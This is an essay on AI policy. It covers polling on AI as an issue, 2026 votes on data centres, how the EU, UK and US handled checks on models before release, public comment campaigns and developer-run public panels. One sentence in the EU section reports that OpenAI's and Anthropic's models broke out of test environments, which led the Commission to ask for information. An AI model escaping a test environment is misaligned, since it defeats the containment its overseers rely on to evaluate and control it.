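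Support for regulation says little about how much people care. Navigator Research asked Americans to choose the five issues on which the president and Congress should focus:

| Month | Placed AI among their top five issues |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | 7% |
| August 2026 | 11% |
| September 2026 | 16% |
| October 2026 | 21% |

AI rose more than any other issue Navigator tested that year and drew level with crime and taxes. But it was far behind inflation and the cost of living (61%), jobs and the economy (44%) and health care (41%). Choosing AI also shows fairly weak commitment, since AI may have been someone's fifth choice.

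AI regulation can appear to be a much higher priority when a poll covers only AI. In the Fox News survey, 77% of voters called it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. Harbath reported that 81% of voters thought it essential or important for candidates in the 2028 presidential election to have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection. Neither question required people to choose between AI regulation and other priorities, so Navigator's question would be more useful to a politician who has time for only one bill.

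The increase was too fast for the spread of AI use to explain it. The share choosing AI nearly doubled between August and October, while OpenAI's count of ChatGPT's weekly users worldwide grew by about a fifth. The serious security incidents that AI companies disclosed that summer and the midterm election campaign are more likely causes, but Navigator's report does not compare the increase among users and non-users. If frequent users accounted for most of the increase, their experience might have made them more responsive to the news.

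The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in March 2026 that more Americans were using AI than before, but that more of them also thought it did more harm than good in their daily lives and in education. This is evidence against the idea that concern simply fades as a technology becomes familiar, though use may still have slowed the rise in concern.

### Voting on data centres in November 2026

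In the midterm elections of 3 November, people could act on these opinions, but mostly by voting on data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, counted 41 local ballot contests, of which the side opposed to development won 40. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped to build them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposed review requirement.

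The contests are weaker evidence of national opinion than this suggests. According to the Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026), 21 of the successful restrictions were in Ohio. Some were bans or temporary halts, and others only required approval or changed zoning rules. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worries about how such bans affect innovation, but its point about geography is sound regardless.

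These votes were participation in policy, but it is harder to say how far they were about AI. Opponents were concerned about electricity bills, water and the environment, which would matter even if the data centres had nothing to do with AI. However, CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports exit polls in which voters who thought AI would do more harm than good opposed having a data centre in their community, while those who thought it would help society were more open to one.

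Use of AI, by contrast, made little difference to opinion on data centres. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's surveys, opposition to building new ones nearby rose sharply between spring and summer among users and non-users alike:

| | February–March 2026 | June–July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-users | 53% | 64% |
| Light users | 48% | 60% |
| Heavy users | 48% | 60% |

Whatever increased the opposition seems to have affected heavy users about as much as people who had not used AI in the past month. If personal experience were the main cause, opposition should have changed differently in the two groups.

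Collingridge's reasoning suggests that people will resist limits on a technology they depend on. Heavy users' opposition to data centres is weak evidence against this, because someone can vote against a nearby data centre and go on using ChatGPT, which runs on computers elsewhere. Brent Buchanan, whose Republican polling firm Cygnal held focus groups, said in a webinar covered by Mills that some participants made a similar argument. When he told them that data centres support services such as GPS navigation and Netflix, they replied that these already worked well and asked why anyone needed more data centres.

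AI was less important in voters' choice of candidates. Buchanan said that only 1% of respondents to his post-election poll named it as what drove their vote, the lowest share for any option, but CBS News found that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters. Both results can be right, because a voter may count data centres as one of several major factors and still name the economy as the main one. When Buchanan asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents also placed AI companies alongside health insurers and drug companies.

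Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, noted that the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, one from each party, had become more sceptical of data centres as the election approached. He took this as a sign of public resistance but admitted he had not seen their private polls. This may be a case of voters influencing policy on where to build data centres, but not on how to test AI models. In the same webinar, two of the speakers, Nick Penniman of the reform group Issue One and the Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily, called for checks on models before release, but the voters and workers the speakers described talked about jobs, bills, surveillance and a loss of control.

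None of these election polls, as reported, compares the votes of AI users with those of non-users. Verasight's *What Do American Voters Think About AI Regulation?* (2026) checked respondents against voting records and found that people who had voted supported regulation more than people who had not. The finding doesn't show whether they voted because of AI or whether they used it.

The surveys that separate users from non-users measured opinions, not whether people had written to a legislator, attended a hearing or joined a protest. Heavy users might be more likely to act because they hear more about AI, or less likely because they are more satisfied with existing rules. Questions in the next exit poll about AI use and whether AI affected the person's vote would begin to show which effect is stronger.

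## Lawmaking after ChatGPT and the place of checks before release

In 2023, the first full year of public access to ChatGPT, governments turned their attention to checks before release. The EU agreed on testing duties for the most capable models, the UK set up an institute that tests models before release, and the US government ordered developers to report their safety tests. One might have expected legislators who listen to chatbot users to neglect such checks, because those users encounter only the systems that developers have released. The EU is the most useful case for finding out why this didn't happen, because successive drafts of its AI law show what governments wanted before the public could use ChatGPT.

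### What the EU had drafted by November 2022

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT came out. The proposal already required the provider of a "high-risk" system, such as software that selects job applicants, to check that the system met the law's requirements before selling it. The Act started from product safety law, as *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) explains, and the European Parliament later pressed for more attention to fundamental rights.

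But the Commission sorted systems by intended use and proposed no separate rules for general-purpose AI. A model that can translate, answer questions and write code has no single intended use. National governments, which negotiate EU laws in the Council of the EU, tried twice to deal with this problem before ChatGPT's release.

Slovenia chaired the Council in late 2021 and proposed leaving general-purpose AI out of the law. Releasing such a system "should not, as such, trigger any of the requirements", according to the text in Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021). The requirements would apply only when someone used the system in a high-risk application. A contributor to the online discussion *How do they define general purpose AI systems?* still thought the draft was important because it was the first time a major government had considered rules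 for general AI.

After taking over the presidency, France reversed the Slovenian approach in May 2022. It proposed duties for general-purpose systems that might serve a high-risk purpose, to apply "before their placing on the Union market", according to Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022). France proposed this pre-deployment measure six months before the release of ChatGPT.

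Governments continued to argue about the details that autumn, and Belgium sent comments on the article in question (Council of the EU, *BE comments on second part of third compromise proposal on AIA*, 2022). On 30 November, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT, the lobby group BusinessEurope (2022) published a statement on the text that ministers were about to approve, objecting that broad regulation of general-purpose AI "defies the logic of the risk-based approach". Business was already lobbying against these rules before the public had used ChatGPT, which later made the rules famous.

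Ministers adopted the Council's position six days later. The position applied some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose AI, but left a later legal act to specify how they would apply, following a consultation and an impact assessment (press release, *Council of EU*, 2022).

### What the EU added after ChatGPT

Parliament adopted its own version in June 2023. It wrote duties directly into the law for "foundation models", large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. Developers would have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks before making such a model available, whatever its eventual use.

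The law firm CMS attributes this change to the success of generative AI, which made rules based only on intended use seem insufficient. The French draft shows that governments had noticed the problem earlier, but it tied the duties to a possible high-risk use. CMS is therefore right that the law went further after ChatGPT.

| Date | Text | Treatment of general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission's proposal | No separate rules |
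| November 2021 | Slovenian draft | No duties unless someone uses it in a high-risk application |
| May 2022 | French draft | Duties before release if it may serve a high-risk purpose |
| December 2022 | Council's position | Some high-risk requirements, with details to follow |
| June 2023 | Parliament's position | Duties for foundation models, whatever their use |
| November 2023 | Spanish compromise draft | Basic duties for all models, and more for those with "systemic risk" |
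| December 2023 | Political agreement | The same two levels, with a different test for systemic risk |

Spain chaired the final negotiations. Its draft of 28 November 2023, in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), would have required a developer to notify the Commission of a model with systemic risk if it trained the model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations or made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

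The negotiators then changed both tests. They lowered the computing threshold to 10²⁵ operations, above which the law presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", as *Regulatory Markets* (2023) explains. They also removed the number of business users from the main test. Under the agreed text, which Algolia's *AI Act* reproduces, a model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

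These changes made it easier to apply the law before release. A developer can count computing operations during training, but it can't know how many businesses will sign up until it offers them the model. If public access had drawn negotiators' attention to products in use, they would have had good reason to keep the popularity test. The lower threshold also covered a handful of existing models, whereas 10²⁶ would probably have covered none.

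The duties were nearly dropped. Just before the final talks, Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise* reported that France, Germany and Italy did not support Spain's approach. They preferred self-regulation through codes of conduct. France had proposed the first duties in 2022, but it now had a prominent AI developer, Mistral, that opposed strict rules for models.

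A study by Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith of what businesses and other organisations thought of the AI Act makes this explanation more plausible. According to Best, Robles and Mallinson (2024), in *The future of AI politics, policy, and business*, the study found that businesses were more critical of the regulation than other organisations, to a degree that depended on the strength of their country's AI industry. ChatGPT's success may therefore have strengthened both sides in the EU. It made the models seem more important to regulate, and it gave governments and investors a reason to protect the companies that built them.

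### Which EU duties apply before release

Article 55 of the final law requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and to assess and reduce the risks. Developers must also protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. According to the law's preamble, they should evaluate a model in particular before it first goes on the market. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the computing threshold, or of learning that it will, which can be long before release.

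Spain's draft of 28 November applied this duty only to risks from a model's release and use. The final wording also covers risks from its development. The risks covered include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

But the EU does not license models. Developers do most of the checks themselves and can release a model without waiting for the Commission's approval. The EU's rules are weaker than drug approval, but they still require work before release that no user would notice.

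The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, could not enforce the duties until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Stan (2026) writes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can also evaluate a model before release.

The office sent its first formal requests for information that month. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates them to 24 August, while *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (Mondaq) gives 29 August. One set concerned safety, security and independent evaluation. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The office's first concerns therefore included pre-deployment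 measures, but it also contacted many companies about copyright.

After OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke out of test environments, the Commission asked for more information about the number of incidents, their effects in the EU and the companies' changes to their safety practices, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported that the Commission also began building secure facilities to test the most advanced models itself. By late November, it had not announced any fine or withdrawal under these rules.

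Uuk describes an open letter in which researchers, members of the European Parliament and nonprofits asked the EU to verify developers' claims about computing power and test results, because the system's strictest duties depend on what developers declare about their own models. Ordinary users can do little to help. According to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), the office's public complaints tool does not accept complaints about the duties of model developers.

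Other parts of the law fit the claim about displacement better. In May 2026, negotiators agreed on amendments that postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The EU had begun in 2021 with these rules, which require checks before sale. From December 2026, the amendments also ban AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. Since January, the Commission had been investigating such images from Grok, a chatbot that anyone could use on the social network X.

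The EU acted quickly on a harm people had seen but delayed checks on many less visible ones. The ban may not have caused the postponement, since companies had complained about the cost of the high-risk rules for years and the technical standards for applying them were late. The new ban also affects what developers do before release, because they have to build systems that refuse prohibited requests.

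### The UK changed course between March and June 2023

The UK was initially less favourable to pre-deployment measures. In July 2022, its government wanted existing regulators to supervise AI use in their own sectors with a light touch, and it wanted no rules for the technology itself. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) traces how this policy developed and what ChatGPT changed.

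The government restated the policy in a white paper in March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, when it had reached 100 million monthly users. The government recognised that models like the one behind ChatGPT might transform society, but thought it "would be premature to take specific regulatory action". Widespread public use had led the government to discuss these models in the white paper, but not to change its plans for them.

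Several things then happened in quick succession:

- In late March, the Future of Life Institute published the open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4.
- In May, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic met the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. They discussed existential risk and argued that the UK could lead an international summit.
- On 30 May, the same three executives and many researchers signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.
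- In June, Sunak announced the summit. His government also turned a £100 million taskforce, which it had set up mainly to build British AI capacity, towards safety.

The sequence suggests that experts and companies had more direct influence than users. When the Conservative MP Damian Collins argued for stronger rules in Parliament, he referred to the open letter. He wanted companies to show that their systems were safe, rather than users having to prove that they had already been harmed. This is an argument for moving measures from after release to before it, and people can make it without having used a chatbot.

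Representatives of 27 countries attended the summit at Bletchley Park in November. Sunak had complained beforehand that only developers were testing the most advanced models, and said they should not be "marking their own homework". At the summit, governments and developers agreed to work together on testing models, and the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, found that the institute began large-scale tests as soon as his company gave it access. He said he would once have expected a government testing body to go badly wrong.

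Attention to checks before release clearly increased, but legal duties did not. Companies gave the institute access voluntarily, and Sunak said the UK's answer was "not to rush to regulate". Labour promised binding rules for the most powerful models before it won the election in July 2024. Ritchie and colleagues suggest that it held back partly because it feared losing investment from companies that could easily go elsewhere. A government update in September 2026 still listed no bill on frontier AI.

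In *Generative AI, generating crisis*, Sarah Cheung (2025) found that the release of prominent generative AI models in late 2022 and early 2023 led to widespread concern about threats to humanity. She concluded that the UK changed its approach in response to this sense of crisis and to the description of AI as a threat to the public interest of all humanity.

Cheung's finding supports the view that release can increase engagement among policymakers. It is weaker support for OpenAI's claim that people learn from experience, because policymakers can get a sense of crisis from a newspaper or a meeting with a chief executive. Her method, which concentrates on the ideas that shape policy, is a good way to find out how officials came to see AI as a threat. But it can't separate the effect of constituents using ChatGPT from the effect of the people who interpreted ChatGPT for officials.

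GPT-4 could also explain the timing. OpenAI released it two weeks before the white paper, when civil servants had probably written most of the paper. GPT-4's capabilities could have alarmed experts and officials in the following months even if only a few people had been able to use it.

### The US federal order and its revocation

American officials, like European ones, had thought of pre-deployment measures before the public had access to ChatGPT. In October 2022, eight weeks before its release, the White House published a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. The document's first principle was that systems should be safe and effective, and it recommended testing them before deployment. It was not binding, and it mostly concerned systems that make decisions about people, such as whether they get a loan.

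Company executives were prominent in what followed. In Senate subcommittee testimony in May 2023, Altman proposed a new agency to license the most capable models. In July, seven companies, including OpenAI, promised the White House that they would test their models before release, with outsiders taking part. In September, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer invited executives to a closed meeting on AI, the first of a series that also included civil society groups, The Hill reported.

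President Biden signed his executive order on 30 October, two days before the Bletchley summit. Developers training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations had to tell the government about the training run, how they protected the model and the results of their safety tests. No existing model had reached that threshold, so the requirement applied to future systems that users had not yet tried. The order did not let the government stop a release when the test results were bad.

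President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Commerce Department had proposed a detailed reporting rule the previous September but had not finished it. Public use of ChatGPT probably did not cause the revocation. The Republican Party had promised to revoke the order in its July 2024 platform, and Trump's replacement order aimed to remove barriers to American leadership in AI. If the Democrats had won, the duties would probably have continued, even with the same number of people using ChatGPT.

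The episode also shows that a government can easily drop a measure the public does not notice. If a new president cancelled a popular refund, the people expecting it would complain. Public access to AI tools may therefore do little to protect a pre-deployment measure, even if it helped to create one.

### State laws on frontier developers

American states had long been more willing than the federal government to pass AI laws, as Best and colleagues noted in 2024. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill would have required developers of very large models to have a safety plan before training and to hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it.

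Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest models without considering whether anyone used them in risky settings or for important decisions. His preference for regulating uses is close to what the displacement claim predicts. But he had also heard from companies that employ many Californians, and the same argument would have suited a governor who wanted to please them.

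A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a milder law by the same senator, Scott Wiener. It requires large developers to publish their approach to catastrophic risk, publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it, and tell the state about serious safety incidents. It does not let California block a release. Two weeks later Newsom signed a law on companion chatbots, so responding to harm among users did not stop lawmakers from also regulating frontier models that session.

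New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, a law on frontier developers. The states began to replace some of what the federal government had dropped, while the White House accord of September 2026 remained voluntary.

The change from SB 1047 to SB 53 is hard to interpret as a gain or a loss for pre-deployment measures. Unlike SB 1047, California's SB 53 became law, but it dropped the earlier bill's duty to withhold dangerous models. Comparing the number of bills would miss this difference, because each would count as one.

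### Officials who used ChatGPT themselves

The clearest case of an official using an AI tool before acting on AI policy is Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California. In January 2023 he asked ChatGPT to write a resolution in his name supporting more attention to AI in Congress, and he introduced the result unchanged. The resolution called in general terms for AI that was safe, ethical and respectful of privacy, but it did not require developers to do anything before or after release.

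Lieu's use of ChatGPT was real participation in policy, but it probably did not create his interest in AI. He has a degree in computer science, and he had sponsored a bill to restrict police use of facial recognition two months before ChatGPT came out. The chatbot was a good way for him to get other people's attention, since his resolution about AI was news only because AI had written it.

Barry Finegold, a Massachusetts state senator, did something similar that month when he filed a bill that ChatGPT had helped to draft, and said so in its title. The bill would have required companies behind large generative models to register with the state's attorney general and assess their risks regularly. It did not become law, but it was more specific than Lieu's resolution. It shows that someone who has used a chatbot can ask for more than a correction to the product.

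President Biden's case was different. Others showed him what AI could do, and nothing he saw or heard about required public access to AI tools. His deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that Biden had seen fake images of himself and his dog and had heard about cloned voices. Reed added that a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI had given the president more to worry about.

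We cannot tell from so few cases how often using ChatGPT leads to action. Reporters write about the congressman who used it to draft a resolution, but not about the hundreds who tried it and did nothing. Even the survey that found growing support for regulation among local US officials did not cover whether they had used ChatGPT.

### How far public access explains these decisions

Attention to pre-deployment measures rose in the US, the UK and the EU during 2023. Over the next year or so it fell in the US, while British plans for binding rules stalled. Attention began to recover in the American states in September 2025 and grew again in the EU in the summer of 2026. The number of people using ChatGPT grew throughout, so growing use alone can't explain why attention rose, fell and rose again.

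Changes of government explain the American decline well, but not the British delay, since the new British government had promised stricter rules than the old one. Companies lobbied both for and against regulation. Executives encouraged Sunak to hold a summit and told Congress they wanted regulation, but several of their companies opposed California's bill, which would have bound them. A company can more easily support checks before release in general than a particular law with penalties.

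Competition with China also had mixed effects. The US restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, before ChatGPT's release. Politicians later cited the race with China as a reason to remove obligations from American developers. But Sunak invited China to the Bletchley summit because he thought an agreement without it would mean much less, and China endorsed the summit's declaration on frontier AI.

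What each government already had under way may better explain why the three results differed. Chatham House argues that whether a crisis leads to effective governance depends partly on how people describe it and on whether institutions already have ways to coordinate. In 2023 the EU had an unfinished law to which Parliament could add duties, and the UK had a taskforce it could redirect. Biden could sign an order without waiting for Congress, though an order is much easier to revoke than a law.

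Public access probably had its largest effect by making experts' warnings more persuasive. In 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking warned that AI could end the human race, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom published a book on the subject. Four years later, according to Ritchie and colleagues, a House of Lords committee still considered the real risks "far more mundane". In 2023 similar warnings took only a few months to change British policy.

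By then many politicians and their constituents had talked to a machine that could answer in fluent English, which made the warnings harder to dismiss. But the models had also improved, and more eminent people were now giving the warnings. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, left Google that spring to speak freely about the risks. No country let experts see GPT-4 while keeping it from the public, so historians can't compare the two cases to tell how much of the change depended on public access.

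## Public consultations and panels on AI rules

Anyone may respond when a US agency asks for comments on AI. The responses are a record of participation, which the polls of AI users did not measure. Since ChatGPT's release, two federal requests have each drawn more than 10,000 responses. AI companies have also run panels in which members of the public help write rules for a chatbot.

An agency that wants to issue a binding regulation must publish a draft, invite comments and consider them. The requests for comment compared below were less formal. The government was preparing a report or a plan, so even a persuasive comment could not directly change a legal duty.

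### How many people responded

| Request | Year | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| White House, on the future of AI | 2016 | 161 |
| White House, on federal AI research | 2018 | nearly 50 |
| NTIA, on accountability for AI systems | 2023 | over 1,440 |
| Copyright Office, on AI and copyright | 2023 | over 10,000 |
| NTIA, on models that anyone can download | 2024 | 326 |
| White House, on its AI Action Plan | 2025 | 10,068 |
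| White House, on federal AI research | 2025 | 333 |

The first two counts come from the White House's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) and the 2019 update of its strategic plan for AI research. NTIA, the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration, first announced roughly 1,447 comments on accountability (NTIA, 2023). Its *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy* (2024) gives the figure in the table and says an employee read every comment.

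The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* gives only a round number of comments, but Cornerstone Research's *Using AI to Analyze the Sentiment of Public Comments on AI and Copyright* (2025) reports a total of 10,371. For the Action Plan, the law firm Mintz (2025) reported 8,755 comments within a week of the deadline. That early count was probably incomplete, because the figure in the table, from NITRD, the federal office that coordinates computing research, is higher even after NITRD removed duplicates and irrelevant responses.

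The two requests about federal research are the easiest to compare because they had the same subject. Responses rose from nearly 50 to 333. Interest may have grown even more, since NITRD also considered the Action Plan comments for the research plan, and some people may have seen no need to write twice. Australia had a similar increase. A discussion paper on AI from the country's industry department drew more than 130 submissions, according to *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021). The department received 510 on another AI paper in 2023, as Aaronson and Moreno (2025) report in *Lost in Translation*.

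More people therefore took part after ChatGPT's release, but the subject of a request made a bigger difference than its date. NTIA received less than a quarter as many comments in 2024 as in 2023, although the public had had ChatGPT for another year. The Action Plan request a year later drew about 30 times as many comments as NTIA's 2024 request. Use of AI tools did not follow the same pattern over this period.

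The consultations also differed in how much publicity they received. Aaronson and Moreno compared NTIA's 2024 request with consultations in Australia and Colombia, and found that none of the three governments had advertised widely. Colombia received only 73 responses, more than half of them from academics. By contrast, Tech Brew (2025) listed Paul McCartney, Sam Altman and the governor of New York among those who had written or co-signed comments on the Action Plan. A musician's fans may hear about a request they would never have found on a government website.

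### Form letters and short comments

Individuals wrote most of the responses, including about 1,250 of the comments on accountability and 241 of the 326 on downloadable models. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, counted 755 comments from organisations on the Action Plan, which leaves more than 9,000 from individuals. The White House (2025) took the volume as a sign of the "deep interest Americans have in the future of AI".

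For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues collected 13,698 comments on 40 AI-related requests from ten federal agencies. They excluded 10,452 that were shorter than two pages. Individuals wrote at least 8,327 of the excluded comments, and the other 2,125 were typically a paragraph long.

Tran and colleagues also removed duplicate letters from organised campaigns, and they reproduce two nearly identical ones. One is from an animation artist and the other from the owner of a small business that serves the entertainment industry. Both writers accuse OpenAI and Google of training AI on their work without consent or payment, then selling the results to their clients. Using a template doesn't make the complaint insincere, since the writers adapted it to their own jobs. But a thousand such letters may show only that a campaign reached a thousand people who already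 agreed with it. Comment totals can also understate participation, because a letter with hundreds of signatures counts as one comment.

After removing short comments, duplicates and attachments, Tran and colleagues had 2,664 submissions left. Businesses were now the largest group, with 709. Anyone who reads only the long submissions will therefore see a discussion among organisations, although the full count looks like a popular protest.

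In *The People Have Spoken*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) used a language model to sort all 10,068 comments on the Action Plan. They kept most of the short comments and discarded only 485, such as "Please bring some data centers to Utah!", for lacking a usable policy suggestion. People chose whether to comment, so the responses can't be the representative snapshot of American opinion that the paper calls them. Only about 3 in every 100,000 Americans commented, and those who were satisfied with AI policy had little reason to.

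### Commenters described losses more than use

According to IAPP, nearly all the individuals who commented on the Action Plan were worried about copyright. The Copyright Office's inquiry asked, among other things, how developers collect works for training and whether the law already allows it. So the two requests that drew more than 10,000 responses were the ones in which many people believed AI companies had taken something from them.

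People raised other worries in the comments on accountability. Imbue's *Where are the good policy ideas?* sorted the comments by theme and found that individuals wrote about lost jobs, discrimination, deepfakes, privacy and AI that manipulates or harms people. Although Imbue is an AI company and had submitted a comment itself, it was more impressed by these letters than by many corporate ones, which often proposed remedies without naming a harm.

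Some commenters drew on their own use of AI. The Authors Alliance (2023), a group of writers, told the Copyright Office how its members used generative AI for creative work, research and routine tasks. In *Hierarchical Narrative Analysis* (2024), a study of public comments on generative AI and copyright, people on the side of AI users wanted regulators to give examples and raise awareness, while their opponents wanted licences and strict enforcement. This fits the British experiment, in which using ChatGPT lowered support for limits. But the comment study grouped people by what they wrote, and a selection effect could also explain the difference.

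None of these analyses recorded whether each commenter had used an AI tool, so they can't show that using one led anyone to comment. The form letters suggest another way in which public access leads to participation. An illustrator who has never used an image generator may still lose work because her clients use one. She learns about AI policy through the lost income, or from a union or trade group, and then writes to the government. If she is right about why she lost work, public access caused her to participate even though she never used the tools herself.

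The form letter also connects personal experience to policy, which the workers in Margalit and Raviv's study did not do. A campaign that explains this connection and tells people where to write can turn a private grievance into a comment within minutes.

### Few comments can be matched to checks before release

NTIA's accountability request dealt most directly with pre-deployment measures. NTIA asked which evaluations developers should carry out before and after deployment, and whether the government should require audits or licences. Its report then discussed certifying some systems before release. But NTIA did not publish the share of individuals who had asked for this. That share can't be worked out from Imbue's themes either, because a person worried about AI harming humans might want a safety test, a ban or the right to sue.

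Carvão and colleagues' categories have the same problem. They defined a "safety advocate" as someone concerned with catastrophic risks from advanced AI, which is different from wanting tests before release. They closely read 45 responses, mostly from companies and other organisations, and found little advocacy for safety in the technology industry, with Anthropic a notable exception.

The copyright comments are hard to classify. A rule that developers must get permission before training on someone's work is a pre-deployment measure, because it applies before release. Artists worked backwards from a finished image to the data behind it, which is evidence against the claim that people who see only released systems will ask only for remedies after release. But a permission rule doesn't address whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack. If legislators hear about training data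 from 9,000 people and about dangerous capabilities from a few dozen, copyright could still displace safety tests.

In 2024, NTIA requested public comment on the benefits and risks of letting anyone download the parameters of powerful models, and on what the government should do about them. Many individuals opposed restrictions. Aaronson and Moreno found that anonymous commenters, some of whom described themselves as artists or systems engineers, strongly favoured open-source AI. More participation in decisions about release does not necessarily mean more support for limiting it.

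California's consultation on frontier models drew even fewer people. In March 2025, experts advising the state published a draft report with a feedback form for other experts. They received just over 60 submissions, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Academia, industry and civil society each sent at least a quarter. The final report explained how the group had used this feedback, whereas most of the 10,068 people who wrote about the Action Plan could not find out how their comments were used.

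### What governments did with the comments

The Action Plan, published in July 2025, did not mention copyright. IAPP found that it also left out a federal privacy law and safeguards for high-risk uses, two of the most common requests from organisations. It did include other requests from organisations, such as AI education and investment in data centres and energy. NTIA had also received many comments on copyright in 2023 but said little about it in its report, because other agencies were dealing with the subject.

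In *Whose Voice Counts?*, Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues (2026) used software to compare the topics in the Action Plan with those in the comments. The plan mostly reflected the private sector's concerns about security, policy and development. Individuals had written more about AI's effects on life, which were less prominent in the plan.

This does not prove that the companies' comments persuaded anyone. The administration had already said in its request that the plan should keep burdensome requirements from hampering private innovation, so it would probably have published a similar plan if no company had written. But it is hard to see any sign that the comments from individuals had much influence.

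Two studies that Tran and colleagues cite help explain why. In one, 115 former Environmental Protection Agency officials said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations. The other covered 854 federal rules and found that agencies had left the binding text unchanged in about two-thirds of the cases where they cited a comment. Someone who has used a chatbot for a year can describe her experience, but officials may want a study showing how common it is.

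Comments from universities contained 2.4 times as many citations as comments of equal length from businesses, and those from civil society groups contained 2.3 times as many. Individuals cited the least. Tran and colleagues did not count personal stories as evidence, although a story can reveal a problem that no researcher has studied yet. Companies can also reach officials through lobbying and testimony, so they may lose little by submitting a comment with few citations.

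### Panels run by AI developers

Companies can choose participants instead of waiting for people to write. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, recruited about 1,000 American adults to resemble the population in age, gender, income and region. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues describe the exercise in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024). It had three main steps:

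1. Participants used Polis, an online platform, to vote on proposed rules for a chatbot and to add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.
2. The organisers combined statements with broad support into a "constitution", a list of principles that Anthropic uses to train a model to judge its own answers.
3. Anthropic trained one model on the public's constitution and another on its own, and compared them.

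About half of the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's version put more emphasis on impartiality and on making AI accessible to people with disabilities. The model trained on it showed less social bias on a standard test than the model trained on the other constitution, and did about as well at language and mathematics. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the question positively rather than refuse.

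Participants voted on written rules rather than a model's answers, so the exercise depended little on anything they had learned from using one. The research had a small effect on Anthropic's Claude 3 models. When the company released them in March 2024, it said it had added a principle on disability rights that came from the research.

In May 2023, OpenAI offered ten $100,000 grants for experiments in democratic decision-making about AI. Teams tested ways for people to deliberate on questions such as how a chatbot should discuss public figures or give medical advice. The programme mainly produced methods for consulting the public, and OpenAI said the results would not be binding, at least for now.

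In August 2025 OpenAI published the results of a project in which over 1,000 people from several countries ranked possible answers to the same prompts and explained their choices. Unlike Anthropic's participants, they judged examples of what a chatbot might write. OpenAI compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. The two mostly agreed. Where they differed, OpenAI adopted some changes and declined others, including one that would have allowed political content tailored to particular people.

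These panels fall between policy participation and product feedback. Participants worked on general rules, which matter more than a complaint about one bad answer, but the company running each panel chose the questions and could ignore the results. The companies also kept the largest decisions for themselves, so no participant could vote to delay a model, require an outside test or stop the training of a stronger model. OpenAI released GPT-5 in the same month that it published its participants' views on how models should behave.

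Some of this may be better left to specialists. A thousand people ranking chatbot answers can tell a company which answer they prefer, but not whether a model can help build a biological weapon. They could also say how much evidence of safety they would want before release, or who should decide when the evidence is unclear, but neither company asked them about this.

### Widely used but narrowly governed

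Inga Ulnicane called it a paradox that the public uses generative AI widely but the people who govern it are mostly technical experts. In *Governance fix?* (Ulnicane, 2024), she examined three early international efforts: the G7's Hiroshima process, reports by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, and Britain's AI Safety Summit. In these efforts, governance mainly meant managing risks, and the public was expected to adapt. She found little discussion of what generative AI was for or which social problems it should help solve.

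The term "governance fix" comes from "technological fix", the hope that engineers can solve a social problem quickly without politics. In *Governance fix for generative AI?*, Ulnicane argues that experts approached AI governance in a similar way. She prefers a two-way process in which the public helps set the direction of the technology.

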